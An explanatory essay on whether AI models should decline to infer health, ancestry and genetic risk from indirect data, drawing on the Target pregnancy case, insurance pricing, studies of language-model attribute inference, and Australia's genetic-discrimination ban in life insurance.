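# Should AI models refuse to infer health, ancestry and risk from indirect data?

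## The question, and the insurance ideas it borrows

Attribute inference means using data about a person to estimate a trait they have not disclosed. The data used are called proxies, because they are statistically linked to the trait, as a postcode is to ethnicity. Companies and researchers have long built special-purpose models to make these estimates. A general-purpose AI model can now attempt them on request, from a page of someone's writing, a photograph or a list of purchases. Many of the traits it can estimate are sensitive, meaning that law or custom gives them special protection. Examples are health, genetic risk, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Developers have to decide which estimates a model should decline to give, and whether such a rule would work in practice.

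The standard example predates today's models. In *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, a *New York Times* story, Duhigg (2012) described how the American retailer Target set out to identify pregnant customers. In 2002, two marketing employees asked Andrew Pole, a newly hired statistician, whether he could tell that a customer was pregnant even if she didn't want the company to know. New parents change their shopping habits, and because birth records are usually public, retailers write to them once the baby has arrived. Target wanted to reach women in the second trimester, before its competitors knew.

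Target ran a baby-shower registry on which customers gave their due dates, and Pole looked at how these women's purchases changed as the date approached. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and at some point in the first 20 weeks they stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc. Pole used purchases of about 25 products to give each shopper a pregnancy score and an estimated due date. Pole then applied the score to every regular female shopper in the national database and produced a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant. Much attribute inference works this way. A model learns what else is typical of people who disclose a trait, and is then applied to people who disclosed nothing.

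The story became famous because of an anecdote with weaker support. According to Duhigg, about a year after Pole built the model, a man walked into a Target outside Minneapolis to complain that his high-school daughter was getting coupons for cribs and baby clothes. When the manager called a few days later to apologise again, the man admitted that she was due in August. Duhigg heard this from an employee who took part in the conversation. Target responded to a summary of the reporting by saying that almost all of the statements in it contained inaccuracies, but would not identify them.

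Eric Siegel founded the conference where Pole presented the project in 2010, and he introduced Duhigg to Pole. He confirms that the project existed, but *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) reports that he thinks it very unlikely that the model exposed the teenager. The data analyst Kaiser Fung, whom Harford (2014) quotes in *Big Data*, raises the problem of false positives, since nobody wrote a story about the women who got the same coupons and were not pregnant. Duhigg's article gives no error rate. Its closest figure, an 87 per cent chance of pregnancy, is for a shopper whom a Target employee invented as an illustration. The case is good evidence that a company made and used such estimates, but we can learn little from it about how often they were right.

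### Forming, stating and acting

Target did three things that arguments about inference often treat as one. It formed an estimate when Pole's program gave a shopper a score, stated the estimate when Pole handed the list to the marketers, and acted on it when the marketers posted coupons for nappies.

Target's marketers sent test mailings to a small random sample of women from Pole's list and found that some reacted badly to a booklet full of baby products. So they began to mix in other products, putting a lawn mower next to the nappies and wineglasses next to the infant clothes. An executive told Duhigg that a pregnant woman would use the coupons as long as she did not think anyone had spied on her. Target kept using its estimate that a woman was pregnant but disguised it in the booklet. Fung suspects instead that Target mixed the products because it knew many of the booklets would go to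 women who were not pregnant. In either case, Target used the score to choose a woman's offers without telling her.

When a model states an inference, it also matters who hears it. A woman who asks a model whether her symptoms suggest pregnancy wants the answer. If her father, her employer or a life insurer asks the same question about her, the answer gives them information she may have wanted to keep private.

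A refusal is when a model declines to give an estimate that someone requests, whether or not it could have made one. Refusing keeps the model from stating an estimate, but the model may still make an unspoken inference, which is an estimate it forms internally. That estimate may shape the model's output without appearing there, much as the pregnancy score shaped the booklet. A refusal also doesn't stop a company from having its own statisticians make the estimate. Many of the legal limits on insurers and employers instead restrict what an organisation may do with an estimate once it has one.

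Some privacy law instead tries to control the data that go in. The legal scholar Daniel Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, uses the Target case to argue that this approach is failing. The shoppers thought they were revealing that they bought soap and lotion, but they also revealed something about their health. Giving sensitive data extra protection requires knowing beforehand which data are sensitive. Solove argues that this becomes nearly impossible once a model can draw sensitive conclusions from combinations of ordinary data.

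### Traits people have and traits they may develop

Pregnancy, ancestry and existing illness are present traits. A shopper was already either pregnant or not when Pole's program scored her, so a probability of 87 per cent would measure the company's uncertainty about a fact that a test could settle the same afternoon.

A prediction of future illness can't yet be checked against the facts. Suppose a model puts someone's risk of a heart attack over the next decade at 10 per cent. Whether or not that person has a heart attack, the outcome won't show if the estimate was right. Testing it requires looking at many people with the same score to see whether about one in ten of them had a heart attack. This makes the estimate hard for the person to dispute. Someone whom a model wrongly takes to be diabetic can produce a blood test, but someone it rates as likely to become diabetic has no comparable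 evidence, since being healthy today is consistent with the prediction.

Insurance practice already relies on this distinction. The UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026) reviews an agreement on genetic tests between the government and insurers. It defines a diagnostic test as one that confirms or rules out a condition that symptoms or other results already suggest, and a predictive test as one that estimates the future risk of disease in someone without symptoms. Under the agreement, insurers may use diagnostic results but almost no predictive ones. However, when the government asked for evidence in 2023, it received 57 responses, and over 70 per cent of respondents said they would be unsure how to classify some individual tests.

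### What an insurer does with a prediction

Underwriting is an insurer's decision whether to cover an applicant, at what price and on what terms. For life insurance and similar products it usually happens once, at the start. The UK government notes that a claim may come at any point from the first day to 50 or more years later, and that for most policies the insurer cannot change the terms before then. The insurer therefore has to rely heavily on its estimate of the applicant's future health.

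Pooling makes insurance possible. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Risk Pooling* (2017) describes a health insurance pool as a group of people whose medical costs the insurer combines to calculate premiums, so that the lower costs of the healthy offset the higher costs of the less healthy. Larger pools generally have steadier premiums because random differences in members' costs tend to average out.

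Insurers can pool risk without charging everyone the same premium. Yanes, Tiller and colleagues (2024), in *Future implications of polygenic risk scores for life insurance underwriting*, distinguish community-rated insurance, which charges every customer the same premium, from risk-rated insurance, which bases the premium on an assessment of the individual. Health insurance is community-rated in many countries, but life, disability and travel insurance are typically risk-rated, so an inferred trait can change what a person pays for them.

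The benchmark for a risk-rated price is the actuarially fair premium, which equals the buyer's expected claims before costs and profit. "Fair" is a technical term here, as in a fair bet. Actuarial fairness, by contrast, is the moral claim that each person ought to pay a premium that matches their own risk. Many people move from the arithmetic to the moral claim without noticing that the unstated step needs its own argument. Yanes and colleagues reject the moral claim for genetic risk because, they argue, insurance is supposed to pool risks, not remove high-risk people from the pool.

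### A population of 1,000

An invented population of 1,000 people illustrates these terms. Of these, 100 carry a trait that gives each of them a 10 per cent chance of making a claim of 100,000, in any currency, during the period of cover. The other 900 each have a 1 per cent chance of making the same claim. Everyone buys one policy, and the insurer has no costs other than claims and makes no profit.

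| Group | People | Chance of a claim | Expected claims | Expected cost | Premium that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 100 | 10% | 10 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Non-carriers | 900 | 1% | 9 | 900,000 | 1,000 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 1.9% | 19 | 1,900,000 | 1,900 |

An insurer that can tell the groups apart and prices by risk charges carriers 10,000 and everyone else 1,000. An insurer that sets a single premium must charge everyone 1,900. Each non-carrier then pays 900 more than the actuarially fair premium and each carrier pays 8,100 less, which transfers a total of 810,000 from non-carriers, the larger group, to carriers.

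The trait predicts claims relatively well, since it multiplies a person's risk by ten. But 90 of the 100 carriers can expect never to claim, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as though they were already ill. Nearly half of all claims come from people without the trait.

Claims are also more predictable in a larger pool. The expected number of claims is 19, but if claims are independent of one another, the actual number will typically differ from that by about 4, or 22 per cent. In a pool a hundred times larger, with the same mix of people, the typical difference is about 2 per cent. The insurer can then be confident about its total bill without knowing who will claim.

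The fair premium depends on what the parties know. If nobody can tell who carries the trait, each person has a 1.9 per cent chance of a claim on the evidence available, and the actuarially fair premium for everyone is 1,900. If a model learns to identify the carriers from their shopping, the fair premiums become 10,000 and 1,000, even though nobody's health has changed.

Much then depends on who gets the estimate. If the insurer has it and may use it, carriers are charged ten times as much as non-carriers. If the applicants have it and the insurer does not, a carrier can buy cover worth 10,000 for 1,900, while a non-carrier pays 1,900 for cover worth 1,000 and may decide to go without. The political philosopher Martin O'Neill, writing about genetic information and life insurance, observes that a prudent person in the carrier's position will tend to buy too much insurance too cheaply. Adverse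 selection is this tendency of people who know they are at high risk to buy more insurance when the price does not reflect that risk. As Thomas (2018) explains in *Why Insurers Are Wrong about Adverse Selection*, the insurer then has to raise the common price above the population average, by an amount that depends on how strongly each group responds to price.

### Why genetics is the closest precedent

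Insurers, legislators and patients have argued for decades over genetic test results, which resemble an AI model's health estimates in several ways. UNESCO's declaration on human genetic data gives such data a special status partly because they can predict a person's predispositions, and partly because they can significantly affect the family, including children and later generations. They may also contain information whose significance nobody knows when the sample is taken, which is also true of a shopping history. People do not choose their genes, so a higher premium cannot give them an incentive to have better ones. Many countries restrict how insurers may use genetic test results. *Uninsurable because of a genetic test*, a study of consumers in Australia, mentions Canada, the United Kingdom and much of Europe. Australia has legislated a ban, starting on 8 October 2026, on life insurers'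 use of these results, according to the editorial *Protecting against genetic discrimination requires more than a law* (2026).

The likeness has limits. The variants behind single-gene disorders strongly determine whether a disease develops, as the same editorial notes, but most genetic variants add only slightly to a person's risk. A polygenic score, which sums the small effects of many variants on the risk of a disease, is therefore closer to what a model infers from purchases or writing. Yanes and colleagues also point out that current polygenic scores cannot be used to estimate the risk of close relatives. UNESCO's declaration treats genetic information as part of medical data in general and asks for the same high standard of confidentiality for all of it, which is somewhat at odds with giving genes a special status.

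The larger difference is that a genetic test is an event that a person can decline, and a legislature can define it by reference to DNA and regulate the result. An estimate from indirect data needs no sample, and the person may never learn that anyone made it. The UK government's review acknowledges that AI can generate highly accurate health predictions from existing data without any genetic test, and that this raises new questions about how to define genetic information and how to protect such inferences.

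### Three positions

If Target's marketers had asked an AI model for the list instead of asking Pole, people who have thought about the problem would disagree about what it should do. Some would want it to refuse to estimate certain types of traits from proxies, such as health, genetic risk and ethnicity, no matter who asks. Others would let it answer and have the law restrict what a retailer or an insurer may do with an estimate, but not the making of one. Still others would have it decide by context, so that it would give a woman an estimate about herself but withhold it from her father or her insurer.

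## What models can infer, and how accurately

The choice between these positions depends partly on how accurate the estimates are. If a model rarely infers illness or origin correctly, a refusal withholds little more than guesswork. Published accuracy figures range from chance to above 90 per cent, and much of the variation comes from how researchers chose the people, the traits and the standard of comparison.

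### How weak cues add up

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text. The words people choose depend partly on their age, country and work, so a model that picks up signs of these traits predicts better. It can learn these signs even if no one has labeled the writers by age, country or work.

Models can sometimes infer a writer's location from a single cue. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) quotes a comment about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this manoeuvre.

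Most cues are much weaker, but they can combine. Suppose 1 per cent of people have an illness, and a certain habit is twice as common among them as among everyone else. Learning that someone has the habit doubles the odds of illness from 1:99 to 2:99, which is only a 2 per cent chance. Five such cues multiply the odds by 32 and raise the chance to 24 per cent. Ten multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the chance to 91 per cent. Target's pregnancy score, which drew on about 25 products, relied on the same effect.

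This multiplication is valid only if the cues are independent of one another both among people with the illness and among people without it. Someone who buys unscented lotion may buy unscented soap for the same reason, so the soap adds almost no information. If ten cues carry only as much information as five independent ones, the correct probability is 24 per cent, and a model that treats all ten as independent will be far too confident.

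People are bad at spotting which cues matter. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short synthetic texts, each of which allowed a model to infer one personal attribute, and asked them which of eight attributes it could infer. Participants did only a little better than chance. When they rewrote the texts to block the inference, they succeeded 28 per cent of the time. Paraphrasing was their most common strategy and the least effective, while making the text more abstract or ambiguous worked better. That makes sense if the cue often lies in what someone mentions, because a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the revealing detail.

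### Estimates from writing

Most later work starts from a study by Staab and colleagues, who collected 520 public Reddit profiles and tested how well nine language models could infer eight attributes from them: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The study did not test inferences about health. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer about 95 per cent of the time.

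The 85 per cent figure measures how often a model agreed with a careful human reader. The researchers worked out the labels by reading the Reddit users' profiles, sometimes with the help of a search engine, and the users themselves never told them anything. Where the researchers could find nothing, there was no label to test the model against. They also drew the comments from forums likely to contain personal details, and put nearly three quarters of the 1,184 labels in the two easiest of five grades of difficulty. The study shows that models could match human readers on clues that human readers can find, but not how likely a model is to work out a randomly chosen Reddit user's income.

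Later models have not obviously improved on this kind of test. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured inference on synthetic comments before testing ways to prevent it. GPT-3.5 was right 68 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 71 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68 per cent. This may be because short comments contain too few clues for a stronger model to do much better.

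The cost of inference has clearly fallen. Staab and colleagues estimate that models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and take a 240th of the time. Models can now also search for the data themselves. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts from a few public details, typically a name and an affiliation, and compiles a profile within 10 minutes for under $3, with over 90 per cent of its facts correct. Much of this work is gathering public facts, which is a different skill from inferring a trait. Naming the author of an anonymous text is also a different skill. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that models do this far better for writers already familiar to them.

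In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, only the usernames of 1,384 people on X, formerly Twitter, and let the models look up the accounts. These people had reported their own age, gender, class and politics in a survey, which provides a better check on the models' inferences than a researcher's judgement would. Every accuracy score except o3's on politics was above 50 per cent, which the researchers call substantially better than random guessing.

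Random guessing is a weak baseline here, though. One of the four age groups ran from 25 to 64, and the median age in the original survey was 33, so putting everyone in that group would probably have scored well over 50 per cent. The researchers also merged lower-middle, middle and upper-middle class into one category. In a smaller test with invented accounts, the models guessed gender about as well for suspended accounts, which show only a name and a picture, as for active ones, probably because they used the name.

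### What a chat history gives away

The most informative study for AI developers is Zaman and Garimella's *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), which uses the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers removed messages in which users stated things like their age, gender or religion, then asked Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, to infer each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest.

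They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the model is right when it puts someone in a group with what share of the group's members it finds. They compared the model with a conventional statistical classifier and with a rule that gives everyone the most common answer.

| Trait | Most common answer for everyone | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
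| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The country score is impressive, but some of it may come from easy clues. Brazilians write in Portuguese, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names from the messages before the test. The age score is barely better than the conventional classifier's.

The model identified the gender of about 76 per cent of users correctly, but two thirds of the users were men, so calling everyone a man would have got 66 per cent right. It recognised 89 per cent of the men but only half of the women, and it classed 165 of the 360 women as men. In its written explanations, it often cited technical topics such as Linux or software engineering as evidence that the writer was male.

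Other errors followed a similar pattern. When the model placed a user in Pakistan, it was right 98 per cent of the time, but it found only 53 per cent of the Pakistani users. It placed many of the others in the United States or Britain, citing their fluent English or technical skill. It correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. The model is therefore more likely to produce a wrong profile for someone who doesn't fit its assumptions, such as a woman who writes software in Lahore. People who do fit them are easy to identify, and when the model got gender or country right, it typically needed only the first 5 per cent of the history.

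For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories. YouTube searches gave the best estimate of religion, with an F1 of 0.83 against 0.71 for ChatGPT histories, though guessing "Hindu" would be right for most Indians. No source gave a score above 0.62 for income or 0.52 for voting preference.

### Guessing with almost nothing to go on

A model may also give an estimate when the text contains no evidence. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models to infer a writer's gender, race, social status, location and education from questions chosen to be neutral, such as what to know before going on a cruise. They used 212 such questions. GPT-4.1, Grok-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The models that answered described the writer mostly as a white, well-educated city dweller of high social status,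 and usually as a man.

The researchers did not know who had written the questions, so they measured how readily models guess when asked, not how accurately. For American writers, a guess of "white" would be right more often than not, even if nothing in the question suggested it. A model could therefore have a high hit rate just by guessing the largest group.

Tests of more recent models are scarce. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short answers to an exam question about happiness, written by a 17-year-old, a 28-year-old and a 45-year-old, and asked them to match each answer to its writer. The teenager's answer was the most formal, and the 45-year-old's was about hockey tickets. Matching at random would get a third right on average. In a separate condition, Lee withheld the ages and asked the models to estimate them. An estimate for the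 teenager counted as right if it was within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17.

| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence when matching | Correct free estimates of the teenager's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

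Lee picked three texts that run against stereotype and tested the models on them repeatedly. The 94 per cent is therefore how often Claude Fable 5 solved one puzzle, not its accuracy on writing in general. The comparisons between columns are more useful. The best models could tell which of three known people wrote a text but could not estimate a writer's age from scratch. An employer or insurer studying a stranger's writing usually has to estimate from scratch.

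The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was correct, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. Small changes in context also affected accuracy. When Lee mentioned that the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94 to 69 per cent.

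### Mental health from private messages

Age and gender are useful test cases because researchers can check them easily, but health is closer to what insurers and employers want to know. The 2026 paper *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* lists earlier studies in which language models inferred depression, stress and suicidal thoughts from text. A newer study examines whether such estimates can distinguish one person from another.

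*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten language models could predict adolescents' questionnaire answers from their private Instagram messages. The 80 participants, all American adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and behaviour, donated about 2.4 million messages and filled in eight questionnaires on topics such as loneliness and belonging, sleep, social support and bullying by peers.

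On a questionnaire about how much the adolescents compared themselves with others, the models' predictions were off by an average of only 17 per cent of the scale, but they would not have helped a parent or doctor tell which teenagers were struggling. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was −0.14, so the adolescents whom the models rated highest were, if anything, slightly more likely to have scored low. The average error was small because the models predicted a score near the middle for nearly everyone, and most people do score near the middle.

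The models were better at ranking the adolescents on things that leave a trace in messages. The correlation was 0.38 for how much they communicated about mental health online, 0.31 for discrimination and 0.27 for bad experiences with peers. Even a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation between people. For the other five questionnaires, correlations were close to zero or negative.

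When judging social support, for example, the models often took kind messages as evidence that a teenager felt supported, but some teenagers who received such messages reported that they did not feel supported. The researchers ran these ten models locally to protect the teenagers' privacy. A stronger model might well find more clues, but it still couldn't detect a feeling that the messages don't reveal.

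### Health and race from clinical data

The most striking results come from data that a general-purpose model does not normally have. Researchers usually report them as an AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with a condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans. On X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, although radiologists know of no way to see race in an X-ray. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, but body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and breast density and the pattern of diseases each gave 0.61. The models also worked on different parts of the body, and on images filtered so heavily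 that a person could no longer recognise them as X-rays. The researchers did not find the cue the models used, so nobody knows what to remove from a scan to stop the inference.

Eye scans also contain more information than doctors had realised. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) predicted a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye with an AUC of 0.97. They predicted heart attacks and similar events within five years less well, with an AUC of 0.70.

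More recent models cover many diseases at once. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model that treats a person's diagnoses as a sequence, much as a language model treats words, and predicts which of more than 1,000 diseases will come next and when. It was trained on data from about 400,000 people in UK Biobank, a British research database. Its average AUC was about 0.76 for British participants left out of the training data, and about 0.67 in the records of 1.9 million Danes. An AUC of 0.67 means that when the model compares someone who will develop a disease with someone who won't, it gives the wrong person the higher risk about one time in three.

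*A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues, 2026) describes SleepFM, a model that predicts disease from one night of sleep-laboratory recordings of breathing and of brain, heart and muscle activity. SleepFM predicted 130 conditions with a score of at least 0.75 on a measure similar to AUC that also accounts for when people fall ill. It scored 0.85 for dementia.

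Delphi-2M and SleepFM show that health data can predict much more than the condition a doctor collected it for. Delphi-2M needs a medical history and SleepFM needs a night of clinical recordings, so a person who has handed over either has already disclosed a good deal about their health. These results don't show that a model could make the same predictions from someone's shopping or emails.

Faces are a harder case because anyone can take a photograph. In *FaceAge*, Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate age from photographs of people they presumed healthy, then applied it to 6,196 cancer patients. On average the patients looked about five years older than they were, and those who looked older tended to die sooner. But these patients had already been diagnosed, and plenty of healthy people also look five years older than they are, so the result gives little reason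 to think a model could pick out cancer patients in a crowd.

### Right about a group, wrong about most of its members

Even a good model can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the trait is rare. Suppose 25 people in a population of 10,000 carry a genetic variant, and a model uses indirect data to identify them. If it flags 80 per cent of carriers and 5 per cent of everyone else, it flags 20 carriers and about 499 people without the variant. Only about 4 per cent of the people it flags are carriers.

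Someone the model flags is therefore still unlikely to be a carrier. But the flag raises their chance of being one about 15-fold, from 25 in 10,000. People who argue about inference often mention only whichever of these facts supports their position.

Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. The model classifies about 95 per cent of the population correctly, but a rule that called nobody a carrier would be right 99.75 per cent of the time. The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on how common the trait is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people carried the variant, the same model would flag 800 carriers and 450 others, so 64 per cent of its flags would be correct. An accuracy figure from a study in which half the participants had a condition therefore can't simply be applied to a population in which almost nobody has it.

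But an insurer sets prices for groups, so it doesn't need to be right about each person. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, carriers have a 10 per cent chance of claiming 100,000 and everyone else has a 1 per cent chance, and that the flag indicates nothing else about a person's risk.

| Group | People | Carriers | Expected claims | Actuarially fair premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 519 | 20 | 6.99 | 1,347 |
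| Not flagged | 9,481 | 5 | 95.26 | 1,005 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 25 | 102.25 | 1,023 |

The fair premium for the flagged group is about a third higher than for everyone else. A more dangerous variant would widen the gap. If half of all carriers made a claim, the fair premium would be 2,888 for the flagged group and 1,026 for everyone else.

An insurer can thus have a reason to set prices using an estimate that is too weak to tell a person anything firm, even when it knows that most flags are wrong. If each of the 519 flagged people paid a premium of 1,347, the premiums would exactly cover the group's expected claims, but 499 of those people would be paying extra for a variant they do not have.

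## The case for refusing whole categories of inference

Errors alone will not stop insurers from using such estimates, so some people want models to refuse to estimate certain traits, such as genetic risk, ethnicity and religion, from indirect data, no matter who asks or how accurate the estimate would be. Some of them also believe that making such an estimate wrongs a person even if nobody acts on it, but their main arguments do not depend on that. The best developed of these arguments comes from Australia, where campaigners and officials have debated what a ban on genetic discrimination in life insurance should cover.

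### The parity argument

Suppose a law forbids insurers to use genetic test results, to stop people from paying more because of their genes. If an insurer can estimate the same fact from other data, it can still charge the same higher premium. Any reason for banning the test result is therefore also a reason for banning the estimate.

In the earlier population of 1,000, a model that could identify the carriers from their shopping would end the common premium of 1,900, even if no insurer saw a test result.

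The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Comments* (2025) on a draft of Australia's ban make this argument. The draft protected information about genetic testing, and the Commission asked the government to protect "inferred genetic information" as well. It thought it essential to stop insurers from sidestepping the ban by inferring someone's genetic status from their medical care. It listed evidence an insurer might use, such as prescriptions and regular check-ups for people at high risk, and added "any other indirect method of inferring increased risk or genetic test results". The Commission was thinking of medical care, but that last phrase is broad enough to cover an AI model that infers these things from someone's emails.

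Jane Tiller, an adviser on the law and ethics of genomics at Monash University, made the same request on behalf of more than 60 organisations. Tiller (2025), in *Ban on the use of adverse genetic testing results in life insurance*, gives the example of Lynch syndrome, an inherited predisposition to bowel and other cancers. People with the syndrome may get a colonoscopy every year from the age of 30, and an insurer that learns of these appointments can guess why. Tiller cites reports from Canada that insurers have tried to get round that country's ban this way, sometimes successfully.

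A schedule of yearly colonoscopies can be strong evidence that someone has a Lynch variant. Lacaze, Tiller and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and outcomes of the DNA Screen nationwide adult genomic screening pilot*, screened 10,263 Australians aged 18 to 40 and found Lynch variants in 32 of them, or about 31 in 10,000. Suppose that in a group of 10,000 people, 20 of the 31 with a variant have yearly colonoscopies, and 20 of the other 9,969 have them for unrelated reasons. Half of the people with yearly colonoscopies would then have the variant, compared with 0.3 per cent of the whole group. In the earlier example of a model that looks for carriers, only 4 per cent of the people it flagged had the variant.

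The parity argument is therefore strongest when the estimate is based on something a person does because of a test result. It is weaker for a prediction from shopping, which carries only part of the information in the test result. But a weak estimate isn't obviously more acceptable, since most of the people who pay more because of it don't have the variant.

Australia's legislators tied protection to genetic testing because they assumed there was little else to protect. The Assistant Treasurer's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2026) states that a genetic predisposition "can generally only be identified through genetic testing". That assumption becomes less safe as models improve. The UK government also plans to trial risk scores that combine polygenic scores with non-biological risk factors, so a single number would be partly a genetic test result and partly an estimate from other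 data.

Insurers already infer genetic risk from family history, and Australia's ban lets them continue, which is a difficulty for the parity argument. Someone whose parent has Huntington disease has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the variant, which is more than most models could establish from indirect data. Strict parity would rule out this inference too, but the Commission didn't ask for that, and Tiller asked only that insurers look no further than parents, siblings and children. Supporters of parity therefore need a reason to treat family history differently. They could point out that an applicant who fills in a form about relatives at least knows what the insurer is asking.

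The argument also doesn't establish that a model should refuse. It shows that an estimate deserves the same treatment as a test result, but the Australian ban restricts what insurers do with test results. Extending it to estimates would restrict what insurers do with them, and a model could go on making them. Canada's law also forbids collecting test results without written consent, so applying the same rule to estimates would come closer to requiring a refusal. Elsewhere, people who want models to refuse need further arguments, and they point to the effects of fear and to how easy inference has become.

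### How fear of insurers affects testing

Australia's government wanted a ban mainly to protect public health. People who know that they carry a dangerous variant can have regular check-ups or preventive surgery, but some avoid the test because they would have to tell a life insurer the result.

In DNA Screen, a Monash screening study, Lacaze and colleagues found that 202 participants carried a high-risk variant for Lynch syndrome, hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, or inherited high cholesterol. Of the 165 who went on to a partner clinic, 74.5 per cent would not have qualified for a publicly funded test. Just over half reported no parent, sibling or child with the related disease, so family history would not have warned them.

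The Australian Treasury's *Use of genetic testing information by life insurers* (2024) reports that another 7,642 people registered for the study but did not take part. Of the 591 who answered a survey about why, 338 (57 per cent) gave concerns about insurance as a reason.

The 338 people who cited insurance concerns make up only 4 per cent of those who dropped out, and 92 per cent of the dropouts never answered the survey. The survey therefore doesn't show that more than half of the participants who discontinued did so because of these concerns, as Daniel Mulino, the minister responsible for the ban, told Parliament, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ (2026). If people who dropped out carry high-risk variants as often as those who took part, about 7 of the 338 have one that the screening would have found. If the survey answers were also typical of everyone who dropped out, insurance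 concerns played a part in about 86 missed cases.

The government also funded the A-GLIMMER project to study a moratorium that life insurers had introduced in 2019. Under the moratorium, insurers did not ask for genetic test results unless the policy exceeded certain limits, such as A$500,000 of death cover. The project's *Final Stakeholder Report of the Australian Genetics and Life Insurance Moratorium* calls the moratorium inadequate and recommends legislation. Of the health practitioners surveyed, 39 per cent reported patients who delayed testing because of life insurance, and 18 per cent reported patients who declined testing for that reason. These percentages count practitioners rather than patients, so a practitioner who saw many patients is included even if only one of them delayed or declined testing.

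The project's consumer survey reached few people who had avoided testing. Of its 367 respondents, only 14 people who had not been tested answered the question about insurance, and seven of them said insurance had affected their decision (Tiller, Bakshi and colleagues, 2023, *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia*). The moratorium may have failed to reassure people partly because they didn't know about it, as 84 per cent of respondents had never heard of it.

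In an older Australian study that comes closer to an experiment, researchers offered genetic results to 106 people from families with a high inherited risk of bowel cancer. The share who declined rose from 20 to 50 per cent when the researchers told participants about the implications for life insurance, according to ScienceBlog's *Fear of insurance rejection deters potentially life-saving genetic tests for bowel cancer*.

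Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Australia's Actuaries Institute cited two studies in which only 6 and 4 per cent of people gave insurance as their primary reason for declining a test. Part of the gap arises because the studies asked a different question from the Monash survey, which also counts people who worry about insurance but worry more about bad news. But the *Study protocol* for A-GLIMMER mentions an American study in which 25 per cent of those who declined to take part gave insurance discrimination as their primary reason. Fear of insurers clearly stops some people from getting tested, but we can't tell from these figures how many.

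The evidence doesn't establish Tiller's claim, in Monash University's *Genetic discrimination ban paves the way for expansion of life-saving DNA screening*, that genetic discrimination is the most significant barrier to testing. Tiller led A-GLIMMER, co-leads DNA Screen and campaigned for the ban for almost a decade. Much of the evidence for deterrence therefore comes from people who wanted the law changed, while much of the evidence against it comes from the insurance industry.

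According to the industry's own figures, Australian life insurers made more than 200,000 underwriting decisions in 2022, and a genetic test led to a worse outcome for the customer in 90 of them. If so few cases can make people afraid to get tested, AI inferences could cause similar fear even if insurers rarely used them.

A clear rule may reduce the fear. In surveys by the charity Ovarian Cancer Australia, 26 per cent of people who declined a genetic test in 2018 cited uncertainty about life insurance, compared with 13 per cent in 2022, after the moratorium began. The surveys had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the fall.

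Inference could spread this fear from tests to ordinary behaviour. A person who worries about a genetic test can decline it, but if insurers infer genetic risk from colonoscopies, a person has to skip the colonoscopy to avoid suspicion. That is more dangerous, because screening and removing polyps more than halves the risk of bowel cancer in people at high genetic risk. If insurers infer risk from purchases or questions to a chatbot, people may stop buying or asking. One American patient quoted in *Cancer genetic testing uptake in the primary care setting* was already nervous "to have anything on my medical record". However, the studies above measured fear of tests, so it is still a prediction that people would change their everyday habits to avoid inference.

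### Cheap inference for anyone

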